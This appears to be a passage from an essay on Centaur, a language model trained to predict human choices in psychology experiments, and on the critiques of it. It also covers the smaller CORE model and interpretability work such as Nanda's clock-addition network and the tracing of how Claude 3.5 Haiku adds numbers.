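A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of 64%, and 0.56 to a probability of 57%. Centaur beat the existing models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had a model to compare. The training data contained no three-option tasks of this kind and no logical reasoning, so Centaur had learned something that carried over to new experiments.

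Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices, feeding each one back in as part of the session. In a game with two sources of reward, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did. The Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack said Centaur was the first model to do all these types of tasks just as a human subject would (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, The New York Times).

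The paper describes a model that predicts behaviour in any domain as an important step towards a unified theory of cognition, and turning Centaur into such a theory as the next step. One case study shows how that might work. Participants read four experts' ratings of two products and chose one product. A second language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule didn't. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A readable formula that blends the two considerations then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. In this case the formula explains the choices, and Centaur helped the researchers find it by showing where the first rule failed.

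### Whether Centaur uses the task

A model can predict people's choices well without using the information they based those choices on. Musslick (2025) gives the example of a participant who must notice when the better of two options changes. Suppose she chooses the left option fifty times and then the right option fifty times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule made the choices itself, it would never switch.

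*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the text described no task, and it did worse in other tests that removed the person's earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. With only the button presses left, it beat them on two. When given a false instruction always to answer J, it still predicted what people had done. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

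The false instruction is weak evidence for that conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and those people never saw the instruction. The rest of the text showed them pressing other buttons, so a good predictor should ignore the instruction. Removing information is a fairer test. Centaur did best on every task when it had the original text, so it was using some of what the text contained.

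Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated these sources of information more carefully. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then hid the content of the stimuli and feedback while keeping the layout of the text and the earlier choices. Across 27 experiments, this removed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models were therefore not relying on earlier choices alone. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut objection, though it comes from smaller models and not from Centaur itself.

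Oh and Gobet nevertheless deny that such models are theories of cognition, because they do not specify any process that generates a choice. They see the models as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a real theory could still improve.

### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make a more basic objection, which would apply even if Centaur used every word of its instructions. They argue that Centaur leads to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They compare it with programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which model many tasks with one fixed set of mechanisms for memory, learning and action, and so rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember a long list better than a short one, or an event better the longer ago it happened. Orr and colleagues think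 that Centaur's method would fit such data as readily as real data. They also ask what a failed prediction would refute. The fault could lie in the training data, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion weights, and none of these is a claim about the mind.

Binz and colleagues had shown that, in a set of economic games, Centaur guessed people's moves correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player's only 35% of the time, much as people do. This result concerns the finished model, but Orr and colleagues object to the method, which could presumably have produced an equally good model of the artificial player if the training data had come from that player.

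Some of Centaur's behaviour supports its critics. In tests by critics, described in *Science* (2025), it could recall far more digits than people can and give reaction times no human could match. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy": concluding that a machine uses the same process as people because its answers match theirs. Da Pelo and colleagues tested Centaur on the task with the changed cover story.

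In the original story, a player chooses between two rockets. The first usually flies to planet A and sometimes to planet B, and the second does the reverse. The player may find treasure on either planet. Suppose the first rocket makes a rare trip to B and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whichever choice led to treasure will take the first rocket again, while one who considers the routes will take the second, because it usually goes to B. People use a mix of both strategies.

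Da Pelo and colleagues derived three requirements for a human-like process from research on this task. The system must adjust its estimates after each outcome, work out the value of a rocket from its routes, and hold information in a memory with human limits. They credit Centaur only with holding the information, for one sixth of the available score. They report that other language models came close to Centaur's fit without training on people's choices, once they could look up a description of the task's rewards.

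That last result supports their point that a model needs little to match behaviour on this task. However, they estimated the other models' probabilities by repeated sampling, and they warn that the comparison is not like for like. Their scoring is more questionable. Centaur fails the learning requirement because its weights stay fixed during the task, but a language model can learn from its input without changing any weights. Scoring a model against a theory of how people do the task also assumes that the theory is correct.

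Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur's creators assume functionalism by default. But the assumption they describe, that matching outputs is enough, is closer to behaviourism, as Da Pelo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Functionalists can deny that Block's lookup machine thinks, so they should agree that Centaur's scores do not settle how it is organised internally.

### A smaller model built from known principles

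Centaur's creators did not reply to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results before it published its article, but their later papers indirectly answer some of the criticism. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on further experiments outside its training data and found that it predicted people's behaviour moderately better than the model it came from. This is evidence against the charge that Centaur had merely memorised its training experiments.

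The same paper found that language models predicted people's choices slightly less well after developers had trained them to be helpful assistants or to reason correctly, and the drop was larger in newer models. This adds to the tension over multiple realizability because, if the trend continues, the training that makes networks more useful and better at reasoning will also make them worse models of people.

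The closest thing to a reply on mechanism is *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026). It concedes that Centaur is a black box and describes a replacement called CORE, which has 452,608 adjustable numbers instead of 70 billion. CORE consists of six layers of memory. Each layer does the following with every piece of the text:

1. It retrieves what its memory predicts at this point.
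2. It subtracts the prediction from what actually arrived.
3. It lets its older contents fade by an amount that depends on the context.
4. It stores the difference, so that it learns most from surprises.

The second and fourth steps follow the error-correcting rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed for animals. On new participants from 62 studies, CORE averaged about 0.44 per choice and Centaur about 0.65. The comparison probably favours CORE because it had trained on other participants in the same experiments, while Centaur had trained on an earlier collection.

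Binz and Schulz also ran CORE as a simulated participant and looked for 67 effects that the original studies had reported. It reproduced 50, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement, which depend on people's knowledge from outside the laboratory. When they reduced the model from six layers to one, it reproduced 22 effects, and when they instead removed forgetting, it reproduced 42.

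CORE therefore answers part of Orr and colleagues' challenge. If the version without forgetting had done just as well, that would have counted against a particular claim about the mind. But removing a part shows only whether CORE depends on it, and people might produce the same effects differently. Binz and Schulz also admit that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not, because training still determines how each layer selects what to store, retrieve and forget.

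### A network that adds on a clock face

Looking inside a trained network can show which operations it performs, and a small example shows how complete such an account can be. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours wrap around after 12. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first and started to get the remaining pairs right only much later in training, by which time it was adding numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle.

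The procedure is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. Nine is at 270 degrees and five at 150. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for nine and (−0.87, 0.5) for five.
2. Combine them with two formulas from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60 degrees, or two o'clock.
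3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that position. Two scores 1, one and three score 0.87, and eight, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

On a single dial of 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network used five dials that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

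Nanda and colleagues found the cosines and sines in the network's weights and activations, then tested their account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five speeds made its answers worse. Removing everything except the five speeds from its final scores did no harm. Unlike Centaur's prediction scores, this account breaks the capacity into simpler operations, ties each one to parts of the network, and explains why the network succeeds on pairs it never saw.

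The explanation still applies only to the network. Nobody supposes that people use trigonometry to work out what time it will be five hours after nine. Not all networks use this procedure either. Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same problem average the two positions instead of multiplying. On a clock, the midpoint between nine and five is in the direction of seven, and twice seven is fourteen, or two o'clock. This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as three and nine, because their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction. As Marr would have expected, researchers can tell the two procedures apart by their different weaknesses.

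### How far the method reaches

Large language models are much harder to analyse, partly because a single unit usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Many items have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular city or a mistake in computer code. But the rewriting loses information. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder in 2024, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

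In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used related tools to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. People can be wrong in the same way about how they solved a problem, so neither people's explanations nor models' can replace examining the process. The researchers reported that their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

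Researchers have since extended the approach to other kinds of network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which researchers found interpretable features in models that control robots and used them to steer the models' behaviour. In language models, researchers have identified particular parts, such as the attention heads that treat words as values of a variable. They have not explained a whole frontier model as completely as Nanda explained the network that does clock addition, or traced how such a model finds a new mathematical proof.

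A complete account might not help much if it were too long to grasp. A list of every operation in a network with a trillion weights would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a reader understand the network. An explanation has to leave out most of the detail and still predict what happens when someone changes the network, as the five dials do.

Even a short, accurate account of how a network reasons wouldn't explain how people reason until researchers found the same operations in people. They would have to check whether people make the same errors and, where possible, whether the brain goes through the same steps. They have come closest with keeping track of direction and position, where trained networks and animals share a mechanism. They don't yet have a full account of reasoning in either networks or people to compare.
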